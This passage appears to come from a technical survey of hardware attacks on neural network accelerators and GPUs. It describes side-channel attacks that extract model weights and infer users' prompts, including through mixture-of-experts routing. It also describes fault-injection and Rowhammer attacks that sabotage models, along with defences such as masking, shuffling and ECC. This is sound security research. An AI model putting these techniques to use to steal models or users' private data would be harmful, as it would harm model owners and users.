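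Horvath and colleagues report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network on the older board, and 316 from the first layer on the newer one. The full network has millions of parameters. After the measurements, recovering each 8-bit weight took about five minutes of computation. At that rate, the VGG16 layer from the first section, with 590,000 weights, would take 5.6 years on one computer or about three weeks on a hundred. Horvath and colleagues lacked the resources to extract a full network, but thought that a large company or a government could do it.

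Deeper layers are also a problem because the attacker controls only the network's input but needs zeros at the inputs of a later layer. The attacker can calculate images that produce zeros in the right places, as Gongye and colleagues did, although nobody had shown that this worked for deep layers. The attacker can also use random inputs and keep only the suitable traces, since networks produce many zeros when they replace negative numbers with zero. If half the values are zero, one trace in eight has three particular inputs at zero, so 300,000 usable traces would require 2.4 million recordings.

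When Horvath and colleagues gave the newer board 16 images at a time instead of one, the number of threads in the first layer rose from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough for the attack. The GPU ran most of the extra threads one after another.

### Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* attacked only the general-purpose cores in Nvidia's GPUs. *Kraken*, published in March 2026 by many of the same researchers, extends the attack to the GPUs' matrix units, called Tensor Cores, which do much more work at once. It does so by predicting a larger share of that parallel work.

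On the Jetson board tested, a group of 32 threads together executes one Tensor Core instruction, which multiplies 16 rows of inputs by weights from eight filters. Each weight is therefore multiplied by 16 different inputs at the same time. The attacker knows these inputs, so one guess at the weight is enough to predict the bit flips in all 16 resulting registers. The attack adds up the 16 predictions and compares the sum with the measured emissions.

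Under the noise model, predicting k of n independent results instead of one raises the correlation from √(1/n) to √(k/n). With k = 16, the correlation is four times as high, so the attack needs about one-sixteenth as many traces.

Each weight also contributes to several instructions at different times, because a filter slides across the image. To combine this information, the researchers added the predictions for two or three instructions and squared the sum of the corresponding measurements. In the example they show, combining three instructions ranked the correct weight first after little more than 10,000 traces.

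The test network had two layers of 32 filters, each 3 by 3, with 8-bit weights. The attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. *Kraken* gives two figures, 300,000 and 100,000, for the average number of traces needed without combining moments. It compares this with "millions" for *BarraCUDA*, but *BarraCUDA* reports an average of about 300,000 for 8-bit weights. It is therefore uncertain whether the *Kraken* attack needs fewer traces, although its target was more parallel and ran at a higher clock speed.

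The conditions favoured the attacker. The probe was just above the exposed chip, near one of the multipliers. The attacker also chose the inputs, setting three of the four used for each result to zero, so that each result depended on only one unknown 8-bit weight. Without the zeros, the attacker would have to guess four weights at once, as in *BarraCUDA*.

### Measurements from a metre away

The researchers also placed an antenna 100 cm from an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, with a sheet of glass in between. The GPU ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The emissions clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, and also showed that larger batches of requests took longer.

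They then tested whether single weights leaked at that distance. For one row in each of three matrices, they assumed that the attacker knew the first seven weights, and tried to find the eighth from 5,106 possible values. They used two million traces, recording each of 4,000 inputs 500 times. The correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. These ranks are far better than chance, but the attack identified only one of the three weights. They conclude that the leak exists but is not yet practical to exploit.

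A language model also makes it hard for an attacker to choose inputs. It replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker can't set three of every four numbers to zero. A proposed workaround requires at most about 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight, but the attacker would still have to hold part of the sum constant.

However, many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker who can download the open model needs to recover only the additional weights.

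### Fifteen PEs and a whole GPU

It may seem odd that CPA fails on a simple array of eight PEs but works on a GPU with 32 Tensor Cores. The attackers were measuring and predicting different things:

| | Brosch and colleagues | *Kraken*, near the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Power of the whole chip | Emissions from a small area |
| What one guess predicts | One register | 16 registers |
| Different weights that share an input | One for every PE | Eight per instruction |
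| Inputs | Random | Chosen, three in four set to zero |
| Moments used for each weight | One | Up to three |

The kind of sharing matters most. Sharing an input among PEs with different weights adds support for wrong guesses, while sharing a weight among PEs with different inputs adds support for the correct guess, because every extra result depends on the same unknown. A Tensor Core shares both inputs and weights. By predicting all 16 uses of a weight, the attacker turns most of the independent noise into signal, leaving eight weights that share each input. Eight is below the limit of 15 in Brosch and colleagues' noiseless simulation, which may help explain why the attack worked.

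Both studies therefore indicate that measuring a whole chip's power while predicting the activity of only one multiplier is a poor attack on a parallel accelerator. They don't show how well it would work on a large systolic array, such as the 64 by 64 one in the Edge TPU. Rows in that array share inputs among many more weights than a Tensor Core instruction does, but a weight-stationary array also holds each weight in place while many inputs pass. In the VGG16 layer, each weight takes part in about 3,100 MACs per image. An attacker who could combine even a fraction of these MACs would get much more information about the weight from each trace.

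### Masking

CPA works only if the attacker can predict the numbers inside the chip. Masking prevents this by splitting each sensitive number into random parts, called shares. Suppose the input is 7, the weight is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 256, meaning that totals wrap around to zero at 256. The chip draws a random number, say 200, and calculates the other share as 7 − 200, which is 63 modulo 256. It then multiplies each share by the weight:

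```
5 × 200 = 1,000 = 232 (mod 256)
5 × 63  =   315 =  59 (mod 256)
232 + 59 = 291 = 35 (mod 256) = 5 × 7
```

The chip draws a new random number for every run and keeps the shares apart for as long as possible. The attacker knows that the input is 7 but not that the chip split it into 200 and 63, so the predicted bit flips no longer match what happens in either register. An attacker can still mount a higher-order attack, which looks for a relationship between several shares at once, but this usually takes many more traces. Brosch and colleagues knew of no such attack on a masked neural network. *Kraken* uses the mathematics of higher-order attacks to combine several leaks of one weight rather than to defeat masking.

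*MaskedNet* (2019) describes the first masked hardware for running neural networks. To show that the protection was necessary, the researchers attacked an unprotected version with one-bit weights. They guessed four weights at a time and needed about 40,000 traces.

Multiplication is easy if the chip splits only the input into shares and leaves the weight whole. If it splits both, it has to multiply every share of the input by every share of the weight. Steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero are also difficult, because neither share alone shows whether the original number was negative.

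Signals arrive at a logic gate at slightly different times, and the brief switching in between can reveal an unintended combination of shares. Threshold masking prevents this by dividing the circuit so that no part receives all the shares of a secret. Multiplying two secret numbers this way takes at least three shares of each, which gives at least nine partial products instead of one.

In a direct threshold version, each MAC uses 37.9 times as much energy as an unprotected one, according to the survey by Lee and colleagues. A design tailored to neural networks reduces this to 5.5 times the energy, with 64% more chip area. Because an accelerator does little except multiply, even this smaller overhead would cancel out much of the reason for building one.

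Brosch and colleagues argue that masking is unnecessary in arrays like theirs with more than 15 PEs, as long as the attacker can measure only the whole chip. That assumption seems safe for a device that nobody can open, but it is riskier for a camera or drone that an attacker can buy and take apart, since a probe near the chip measures fewer PEs at once. Metal shielding would block the emissions that *Kraken* recorded from a distance, but an attacker who has the device could remove the shielding.

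### Shuffling

A defence with less overhead is to shuffle the order of the arithmetic. On every run, the accelerator computes a layer's outputs, and the products within each output, in a new random order. The totals stay the same, but the attacker no longer knows which weight the chip is using at a given moment.

Suppose the chip can compute a weight's product at any of t equally likely moments. It then uses the target weight at a given moment in only one run out of t, so the correlation is t times lower and the attacker needs t² times as many traces. With 16 possible moments, an attack that needed 20,000 traces needs about five million. Brosch and colleagues consider this increase enough to make an attack difficult even on a network with only tens of neurons. An attacker can reduce the number of traces needed by adding up the measurements from all 16 moments. Under the noise model, the attack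 then needs about 16 times the original number of traces rather than 256 times.

Shuffling needs far fewer random numbers than masking, but it works only if the chip can change the order of its operations. An array that computes a whole layer in parallel has no output order to shuffle. If all its PEs must also receive the same input in the same cycle, it can shuffle only the order of the inputs. Small accelerators can therefore shuffle the most, and they also need it most, because they have too few PEs to hide a weight among the others.

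## When the work done depends on the data

Many of the numbers in a neural network are zeros, and a dense accelerator spends as many cycles on them as on any others. Designers can save time, energy and memory by leaving this work out, but the amount of work then depends on the data. When Lee and colleagues argue that timing reveals little about an accelerator, they assume that its control is fixed in advance. Each of these features weakens that assumption:

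| Feature | What the chip leaves out | What an attacker may observe |
|---|---|---|
| Zero skipping | Multiplications by zero | Running time |
| Compressed storage | Zeros in memory | Number of bytes transferred |
| Dynamic pruning | Values or channels that matter little for this input | Which addresses the chip uses |
| Expert routing | Most of a language model's weights, for each token | Which weights the chip reads |

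### A count that gives away a weight

Hua and colleagues found that an accelerator can leak its weights if it drops the zeros when it writes a feature map to memory. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the number of values written.

Take a layer with three inputs and one filter of two weights, w₁ and w₂. The layer adds a constant b, called the bias, to each sum and replaces negative results with zero:

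```
first output  = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b
second output = w₁x₂ + w₂x₃ + b
```

Suppose w₁ is −4, w₂ is 5 and b is 10. The attacker doesn't know these numbers but can choose the inputs and count the values that the chip writes:

| Inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ | First output | Second output | Values written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2.4, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 2 |
| 2.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0, 0, −1.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
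| 0, 0, −2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

When only x₁ is non-zero, the first output is w₁x₁ + b and the second is b. The count drops when x₁ reaches 2.5, so 2.5w₁ + b is about zero and w₁ is about −0.4b. The last two rows similarly give w₂ as about 0.5b. A dense accelerator would write two values in all five cases.

The attacker can find each crossing point by repeatedly halving the range of possible inputs. Ten tries narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. CPA needs thousands of traces per weight because the measurements are noisy, whereas a count is exact.

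The attack gives a filter's weights only as multiples of its bias b, which the attacker still doesn't know. If w₁, w₂ and b were all twice as large, every sum would double and the count would drop at the same inputs. If the bias is zero, the output changes sign at an input of zero regardless of the weight's size, so the attacker learns only whether the weight is positive, negative or zero.

A real layer has many filters, and the attacker has to know which one a missing value belongs to. This is easy if the chip compresses each output channel separately. Max pooling can hide a crossing, because the largest value in a window may stay positive when another value drops to zero. Deeper layers are also harder to attack, as they are with CPA.

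### Filter sizes from the edge of an image

Compression makes it harder to recover the model structure from traffic volumes, because the equations for dense networks assume that the chip transfers every weight and every output. AlexNet's second layer, for example, has 614,400 weights. If its developers deleted 60% of them and the chip stored only the rest, the attacker would count 245,760. Dividing this by the 96 input channels gives 2,560, which should equal the area of a filter times the number of filters. But 2,560 isn't divisible by 25, so the attacker would wrongly rule out the layer's actual filter size, 5 by 5.

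HuffDuff, an attack from 2023, gets around this problem by using the compression as a side channel. The attacker sends the network a series of images, each black except for one pixel, which moves inward from the edge. Every weight in the filter passes over a pixel near the centre, but some never reach a pixel at the edge, so the edge pixel takes part in fewer multiplications and produces fewer non-zero outputs. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) analyses the attack and proposes a defence that packs compressed tiles into bins of a fixed size.

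For a one-dimensional image with positive weights, no bias and enough padding to keep the output as long as the input, the numbers of non-zero outputs are:

| Position of the pixel | Filter width 3 | Filter width 5 | Filter width 7 | Width 5, second and fourth weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

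A filter of width 2k + 1 reaches its highest count at position k + 1. Deleting weights lowers the counts, but in the last column the count still stops rising at position 3, which gives the correct width of 5. The method works as long as the filter keeps its outermost weights. In a layer with many filters, at least some probably will.

Shrivastava and Sarangi found such patterns for all three widths at different levels of sparsity, and then in a five-layer version of LeNet. The effect was strongest in the first layer and weakened in deeper ones, though some information still leaked. They also note that some defences disguise a layer's size by adding zeros, which the compression then removes.

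### Guessing the answer from what the chip skipped

Dynamic pruning can leak new information about every input. The weights and filter sizes, by contrast, don't change between inputs, so an attacker who has recovered them learns nothing more by watching.

In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (2021), Wu, Tiwari and colleagues tried to predict the label an image-recognition network gave each image. They considered two kinds of pruning. In fine-grained pruning, the chip drops individual values, such as the zeros that replace negative numbers, and the attacker counts the values left in each channel. In coarse-grained pruning, small extra networks select whole channels to skip for each image, and the attacker sees which channels are missing.

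The attacker needs a copy of the trained network. The attacker runs other images through the copy, records the pruning decisions and label for each image, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the pruning decisions. The classifier can then guess the victim's labels from the encrypted memory traffic.

Wu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard image collections:

| Victim network and images | Categories | Correct on the first guess | Correct when the attacker sees only groups of eight values |
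|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 1,000 | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 64.1% | 40.6% |
| CifarNet with channel pruning, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 61.6% | not reported |

A random guess on ImageNet would be right 0.1% of the time, so even 24.4% accuracy is a serious leak. The last column is for memory that transfers values in blocks, where the attacker can count only the blocks that contain at least one non-zero value. Transferring values in blocks reduces the leak, but the guesses remain far better than chance.

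Wu and colleagues gave the attacker exact counts and left tests on real systems for later. An owner could prevent the attack by turning off dynamic pruning, but the accelerator would then have to do much more computation. The channel-pruning technique the researchers tested can cut computation to about half for ResNet and about a fifth for VGG.

### Timing a matrix unit inside a CPU

In some cases, an attacker may need only the response time. Intel's recent Xeon server processors have a matrix unit called AMX in each core. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that the unit runs faster when its inputs contain zeros. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles with no zeros, 45,953 when half the values were zero, and 38,747 when all were.

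An attacker who can send inputs to a network and time its answers can use this difference to find out which weights are zero. If a weight is zero, its product is zero for any input, so changing that input doesn't affect the time. The attacker sends a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros, then the opposite pattern, and keeps the slower one if their times differ enough. The slower pattern tends to have more non-zero inputs where the weights are non-zero. Over many rounds, an input that meets a zero weight is non-zero in about half of the slower patterns, while an input that meets a non-zero weight is non-zero more often.

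For 64 weights, the success rate rose from 60% after five minutes to 100% after 50. The attack was tested on a single-layer network and doesn't reveal the values of the non-zero weights. At 64 weights per 50 minutes, attacking the VGG16 layer from the first section, which has 590,000 weights, would take about 320 days, and the other layers would add noise to the response time.

Dizani and colleagues suggest that AMX has some form of zero skipping, but their measurements also allow another explanation. The timing difference was large enough to measure reliably only when the unit had been idle and was returning to full speed. If AMX simply skipped zeros, it should handle them faster at full speed too. They propose keeping the unit awake, which increased power use by 2.59% to 12.33%.

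*GATEBLEED* (2025) describes an attack that uses the wake-up delay. To save power, the processor partly shuts AMX down when it is idle, and a single instruction can then take up to 20,000 cycles longer. The delay is visible even when AMX runs inside an SGX enclave, which is meant to protect a program from the rest of the system.

Some networks stop early when their confidence in a prediction is high enough, which leaves AMX idle for longer. An attacker who detects the longer idle time can infer whether an example was in the network's training data, because networks are often more confident about examples they were trained on. The attacker doesn't need to see the prediction or its confidence score.

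### Skipping work as a defence

Skipping work can also protect a network if the attacker can't tell what the device skipped. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) describes such a defence for microcontrollers, which perform one multiplication after another. On every run, the device skips the first-layer multiplications for a random selection of input pixels. The attacker no longer knows which products are in the running total, and later multiplications happen sooner than expected.

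Suppose the device keeps each pixel with probability ½. The attacker's prediction for the jth weight is right only if the device used that weight and made the expected choice for every earlier pixel, which happens with probability (½)ʲ. By the same rule as for shuffling, the attack then needs 4ʲ times as many traces. For the fifth weight, an attack that originally needed 1,000 traces would need 1,024 times as many, or just over a million.

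Ding and colleagues argue that protecting the first layer is enough, because an attacker needs its outputs to attack the second. The defence added less than 3% overhead. They cite figures showing that shuffling increases running time by 18% and masking increases cycles by 127%.

Networks can tolerate some missing pixels. In a test with a handwritten 6, accuracy held up fairly well with half the pixels missing, but small colour photographs lost too much detail. Ding and colleagues therefore added a map that marks the most important pixels so that the device never skips them.

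Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) showed in *Double Strike* that an attacker can exploit this map. In their version of the defence, the program checks whether each pixel is important and, if it isn't, whether to skip it. Important pixels, ordinary pixels that the device uses and ordinary pixels that it skips each leave a different pattern in the power trace. The attacker can therefore label every multiplication, extract those for important pixels and align them across traces. CPA then works almost as well as on an unprotected device.

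With 50,000 traces, ordinary CPA recovered three of the 25 important weights that Casalino and colleagues targeted. After they sorted the traces in this way, it recovered 24. It also recovered the ten less important weights in the test, because the processor leaked information about one multiplication while performing the next.

The test was small and ran on a microcontroller. The network's first layer had only five neurons, and Casalino and colleagues targeted seven weights in each. For every weight, they assumed the attacker had already recovered the earlier ones. They wrote their own version of *MACPruning* because the original code was not available. However, they argue that a version without branches would still be vulnerable, because using a pixel would still look different from skipping it.

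Neither study tested a parallel accelerator. An array with a fixed schedule could set the unwanted pixels to zero instead of skipping them, which would hide the choice of pixels from an attacker who measured only timing. But every later multiplication would then happen at its usual time, which would weaken the defence.

### One run of the network for each token

A language model runs once for each token of its answer, so its running time depends on the request even if the chip skips no computation. Song and colleagues used this to estimate answer lengths, and *Kraken* used it to count tokens.

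The attack in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, from October 2026, goes further and identifies the tokens. Emissions from the Raspberry Pi showed one long period of activity for the prompt, followed by a shorter one for each token. The researchers examined the end of each short period, when the model multiplies a list of 2,048 numbers by a large matrix to score all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The model performs this multiplication the same way every time, but the emissions vary with the 2,048 numbers.

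They recorded about 2,400 traces for each of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression", and tried two methods. The first trains a network to choose among the 50 words, and it was right 97.2% of the time. The second trains a network to estimate the 2,048 numbers, then multiplies the estimate by the model's public matrix to rank the entire vocabulary. For the 50 words, this method ranked the correct token first in 94.3% of traces.

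The attack did much worse on words that were not in the training traces. The correct token was among the first 100 guesses in 67% of traces, with a median rank of 54, which isn't accurate enough to read an answer. But wrong guesses can still reveal the subject. In one version of the attack, the guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient".

The 2,048 numbers also contain information about the prompt. The researchers trained another network on about 2.7 million prompts to reconstruct a prompt's general meaning from the numbers. This step required no extra measurements, because anyone can run the public model to produce the training data.

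The experiment was easier than a real attack would be. The word was always the second token of the answer, the processor ran at a fixed speed, and a signal from the device marked the multiplication in each recording. A real attacker would have to find the multiplication in the recording without that signal.

In this attack, the varying amount of work reveals only the number of tokens. The words leak through a matrix multiplication that is as regular as those on an accelerator, so a fixed schedule would not prevent the leak. A large array might make the attack harder by mixing the emissions of many more multipliers.

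### Which experts the model used

Many recent language models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in a layer and chooses six. The addresses the chip reads now depend on the secret, which is the same weakness the AES tables had.

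In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of experts depended on the text. When they compared prompts about the common cold with prompts about haemophilia, 353 of the model's 1,664 experts had significantly different workloads. For liver cancer and colon cancer, which are more similar topics, the number was 85.

The model processes a prompt's tokens together, so the attacker can learn only how many each expert received. For the answer, the attacker can see which experts the model used for each token.

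The researchers obtained both kinds of information on an Nvidia GPU. The GPU's performance counters showed how many threads each expert used, and this number correlated perfectly with the number of tokens. To identify the experts used for a single token, they used the GPU's store of recent address translations. The attacker fills the store with translations for other data, waits for the victim to generate a token, and then times a read from each expert's weights. A fast read suggests that the victim has just used that expert. Neighbouring experts partly share a translation, which led to an error rate of 3.4%.

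*MoEcho* reports a 99.8% success rate in inferring private details from health prompts and 92.8% in reconstructing answers. The prompts came from synthetic health records, and the attacker chose from known options, such as a list of 116 illnesses. The attacker's program also had to run on the same GPU as the victim, with access to the performance counters and the same copy of the model in memory. Malware on a user's own computer could meet these conditions more easily than another customer in a data centre. An attacker on the memory bus should be able to read the choice of experts from the addresses, without the counters or the stored translations.

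Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied how much text an attacker could recover from a model's expert choices alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, which chooses four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. Each layer has 35,960 possible combinations, so the choices could carry at most 363 bits of information per token. The real figure is lower because the model uses some combinations more often than others and the choices in different layers are related. Adding up the information they measured in each layer gives 206 bits, which is still an upper limit because it ignores the relationship between layers. But identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes fewer than 18 bits.

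A network that processed each token separately recovered 63.1% of the tokens. A second network, which processed 32 tokens together, recovered 91.2% after training on 100 million tokens of web text. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the observed choices with random ones, accuracy fell, but the network still recovered part of the text.

They took the choices for every token and layer from software and did not measure any hardware. On real hardware, an attacker may see only each expert's total while the model processes a prompt, as in *MoEcho*. The 91.2% is therefore a better guide to the risk for answers than for prompts. A busy server often processes several users' tokens together, which would also make the choices for one user's answer harder to isolate.

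The choice of experts might be easier to observe when a model runs on several chips. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that if each expert has its own chip, an attacker who can tell which chips are active knows which experts the model is using.

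## How data reuse and repeated hardware spread injected faults

An attacker who wants an accelerator to give wrong answers can inject an error into its memory or its arithmetic. One error can affect hundreds of results because the accelerator reuses its weights and processing elements (PEs).

### One faulty PE and its column

In a weight-stationary array, each column adds up its own outputs as the partial sums move down. The 2 by 2 array in the first section multiplied inputs with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by weights with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Suppose a fault flips the lowest bit of the 5 in the top left PE, which makes it a 4:

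```
Left column                           Right column
1 × 4 + 2 × 7 = 18  (correct: 19)     1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22
3 × 4 + 4 × 7 = 40  (correct: 43)     3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50
```

Both outputs on the left are wrong, and both on the right are correct. The left output will also be wrong for every later row of inputs whose first number isn't zero.

The array in Google's first TPU has 65,536 PEs in 256 columns. One faulty PE is 0.0015% of the array, but it can corrupt all the outputs of its column, which are one in 256 of each tile's outputs. AlexNet's second layer has 256 filters, so each column of such an array would compute one output channel of 27 × 27 = 729 values. Each filter has 2,400 weights, but a column can hold only 256 at a time, so the layer needs ten passes. The faulty PE can add a new error to the same 729 values on each pass. The filters in the next layer cover all the channels, so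 from then on every output can be wrong.

The dataflow affects how far the error spreads. In an output-stationary array, where each PE accumulates a single output, a PE that multiplies incorrectly corrupts only one output in 65,536. But in either kind of array, if a PE corrupts an input while passing it to the right, every PE further along the row receives the wrong value.

Such a lasting fault could come from a manufacturing defect or from a deliberate attack like the one in the first section, where a dishonest foundry makes MAC units that wear out early.

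### How often the chip uses a wrong number

The damage from a wrong number depends on how many sums it enters and how long it stays in use. For AlexNet's second layer:

| Fault | Sums affected per image | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong product | 1 | One image |
| One wrong input value, away from the edge | 25 positions × 256 filters = 6,400 | One image |
| One wrong weight in memory | 729 | Until someone reloads the weights |
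| One faulty PE in a 256 by 256 weight-stationary array | 729, with up to ten errors in each | Until someone replaces the chip or stops using the PE |

A weight in a fully connected layer enters only one sum per image. In a language model, a weight that every token uses enters one sum per token, so it can affect a thousand sums in a long answer.

A brief fault in one CPU instruction usually falls under the first case in the table. It spoils one of the layer's 448 million products, and the next multiplication works normally. But a CPU fault can spread as widely as an accelerator fault if the program keeps reusing the faulty data or hardware. A CPU running AlexNet also uses each of these weights 729 times, so a flipped bit in a stored weight does the same harm as on an accelerator. A permanent defect in a CPU's multiplier can affect every program that uses it.

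A faulty instruction in memory also does damage each time the program runs it. In *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues changed a single branch in the GPU code of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication. This reduced the accuracy of image-recognition networks from as much as 80% to zero without changing the networks' weights.

Faults are less visible on accelerators than on CPUs. On a CPU, a wrong number may be used as an address or decide a branch, and the program may then crash, which alerts its owner. An accelerator running a dense layer still finishes on time but returns a wrong answer.

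### Using layer timing to aim a fault

The fixed schedule helps an attacker who can inject faults only briefly. In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) attacked an accelerator on an FPGA that two customers shared. The attacker didn't know the victim's weights and didn't see its inputs or outputs.

The two customers' circuits were separate but shared a power supply. When one circuit draws more current, the voltage drops across the chip and signals travel more slowly. The attacker can detect this with a circuit that measures how far a signal travels in one clock cycle. Convolutional layers made the reading fluctuate much more than pooling layers did, and the reading was nearly steady between layers.

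The attack uses the power supply both to observe the victim and to disturb it:

1. The attacker watches the victim classify ordinary images and learns when each layer starts and how long it takes.
2. During a later run, the attacker's circuit detects the start of the first layer and waits a fixed number of clock cycles until the target layer is running.
3. It switches on a large number of power-wasting circuits for 10 nanoseconds at a time. The voltage drops, and some of the victim's multipliers don't finish before the chip reads their results.

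The same waiting time works for every image because the layers always take equally long.

The victim network, LeNet-5, recognized 96.17% of handwritten digits when undisturbed. The second convolutional layer was the most sensitive. With 4,500 strikes during this layer, accuracy fell by up to 14%. The same number of strikes at random times reduced accuracy much less.

The first fully connected layer ran for longer, so it could receive more strikes, but attacking it reduced accuracy less. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because a multiplier that finishes late often repeats its previous result. The correct product appears one cycle later, and a long sum can still include it.

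This attack shows that timing matters, but it is also evidence that a network can tolerate many errors, since thousands of strikes left most answers correct. The attacker could choose which layer to target but not which weight. Luo and colleagues ran the experiment on a development board and left commercial clouds to future work. An attacker who disturbs the clock may need fewer faults. Lee and colleagues cite an attack that significantly reduced accuracy by disturbing 0.1% of an FPGA accelerator's clock cycles, also without knowledge of the model.

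### Thirteen chosen bits and a hundred random ones

An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs far fewer errors to reduce a network's accuracy than one who flips bits at random. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. When they flipped 100 bits at random, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

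The network stored its weights as 8-bit signed integers. Flipping a weight's lowest bit changes its value by 1, while flipping its highest bit changes it by 128. For example, flipping the highest bit of 5 (00000101 in binary) gives 10000101, which the chip reads as −123.

The choice of weight matters even more than the choice of bit. One bit in eight is the highest bit of its weight, so about 12 of the 100 random flips would have changed a weight by 128. These 12 did almost no harm, although 13 well-chosen flips ruined the network. To find the 13, Rakin and colleagues calculated how strongly the network's error depended on each weight, tried the most promising bits, kept the flip that did the most damage, and repeated the process. The search requires a full copy of the model, including its weights.

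Networks that store only their non-zero weights have a second weak point, which is the list of positions stored separately from the weight values. Suppose a weight of 7 belongs to input 1, which the chip stores as position 01. If the first bit flips, the position becomes 11, and the chip multiplies the 7 by input 3. The fault leaves the weight's value unchanged but removes its connection to input 1 and adds one to input 3.

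In *SparseBFA*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2022) searched for the most harmful flips of this kind. For a version of ResNet-50 with 94% of its weights removed, an average of 3.2 flips reduced accuracy from 60% to below 1%. The first and last layers were the most sensitive, and the attack needed 11.8 flips when it could not target them. Random flips again had little effect. Networks with fewer remaining weights were easier to damage, because a position can then change in more ways.

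All these results support the argument that injected faults are less dangerous to neural networks than to ciphers. Lee and colleagues point out that one wrong bit in a cryptographic key affects every operation that uses the key, whereas small random errors barely change what a network does. Designers rely on this tolerance when they build approximate or analogue hardware to save energy. On this view, an attacker has to steal the model before sabotaging it.

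The argument is much weaker for weights in floating-point format, which stores a number as a fraction and a power of two. The common 16-bit version uses five bits for the exponent. The highest of these is zero for any weight between −2 and 2, and changing it to one multiplies most such weights by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.25 becomes 16,384, and in AlexNet's second layer this number would enter 729 sums. With a change this large, the attacker hardly needs to choose the weight carefully.

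### Rowhammer on GPU memory

An attacker can flip a chosen bit without physical access. DRAM stores bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells, and reading one row very often makes charge leak from the rows beside it. If enough leaks before the memory refreshes the cells, a bit flips. An attacker can therefore change data in a row by reading a neighboring row, without accessing the row itself. This attack, called Rowhammer, has been known on CPUs for more than a decade. Lee and colleagues cite a version from 2020 that flipped about 20 chosen bits of a network's weights in under 100 seconds.

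GPUs were harder to attack with Rowhammer because their memory is slower to respond and refreshes its cells more often. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to succeed on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They found only eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested, but one was enough to ruin a network's accuracy.

The attacker and the victim took turns on the GPU. The attacker released a piece of memory containing a weak cell, and the victim's program then loaded its weights there. Two of the bit flips hit the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. In the worst case, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. Two other flips hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

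Lin and colleagues shifted the victim's data by a random distance before each attempt, so the weak cell held a bit from a different weight each time and the attacker didn't choose which weight to damage. Within eight attempts, the exponent flip they examined removed an average of over 99% of the original accuracy across five networks. The attacker had to know the number format and have a weak cell in the right place, but didn't need a copy of the model. The attack failed on 32-bit weights because none of the eight flips matched the highest exponent bit in that format.

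The A6000's error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit, would have prevented all of this. Owners often leave ECC off because it uses about 6% of the memory and, in these tests, slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues later found two cloud providers that rented such GPUs with ECC off by default.

The group's *GPUBreach* attack, which also assumed that ECC was off, flipped bits in the GPU's page tables rather than in a network's weights. These tables determine where each program's data is in physical memory, so an ordinary program that controlled them could read and change the memory of every other program on the GPU. The researchers used this access to copy a language model's weights and to change the matrix library. An attacker with a copy of the weights can calculate which ones to damage, which removes the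 obstacle that protected 8-bit networks.

### What error correction still prevents

The number of flips has risen sharply since then. Earlier attacks spent much of their effort accessing decoy rows, which distract the memory's built-in defence from the rows that cause flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) accesses the rows that cause flips more often than the decoys. With ECC off on an A6000, *GPUHammer* produced 16 flips per gigabyte, the later GDDRHammer attack produced 758, and *GPUThor* produced 114,488. On an RTX A5000, *GPUThor* produced 377,552, compared with 550,000 for a leading attack on CPU memory.

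With so many flips, some fall close together. The GPU's error correction adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like one, in which case the GPU flips a fourth bit that was correct and continues running.

When Lin and colleagues attacked an A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. ECC is therefore still a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to corrupt a weight unnoticed. But each of the 94 detected errors stopped all programs on the GPU until it was reset. The attack caused about one such error per hour, which Lin and colleagues estimate would keep a cloud server out of service for 5.5 hours a day.

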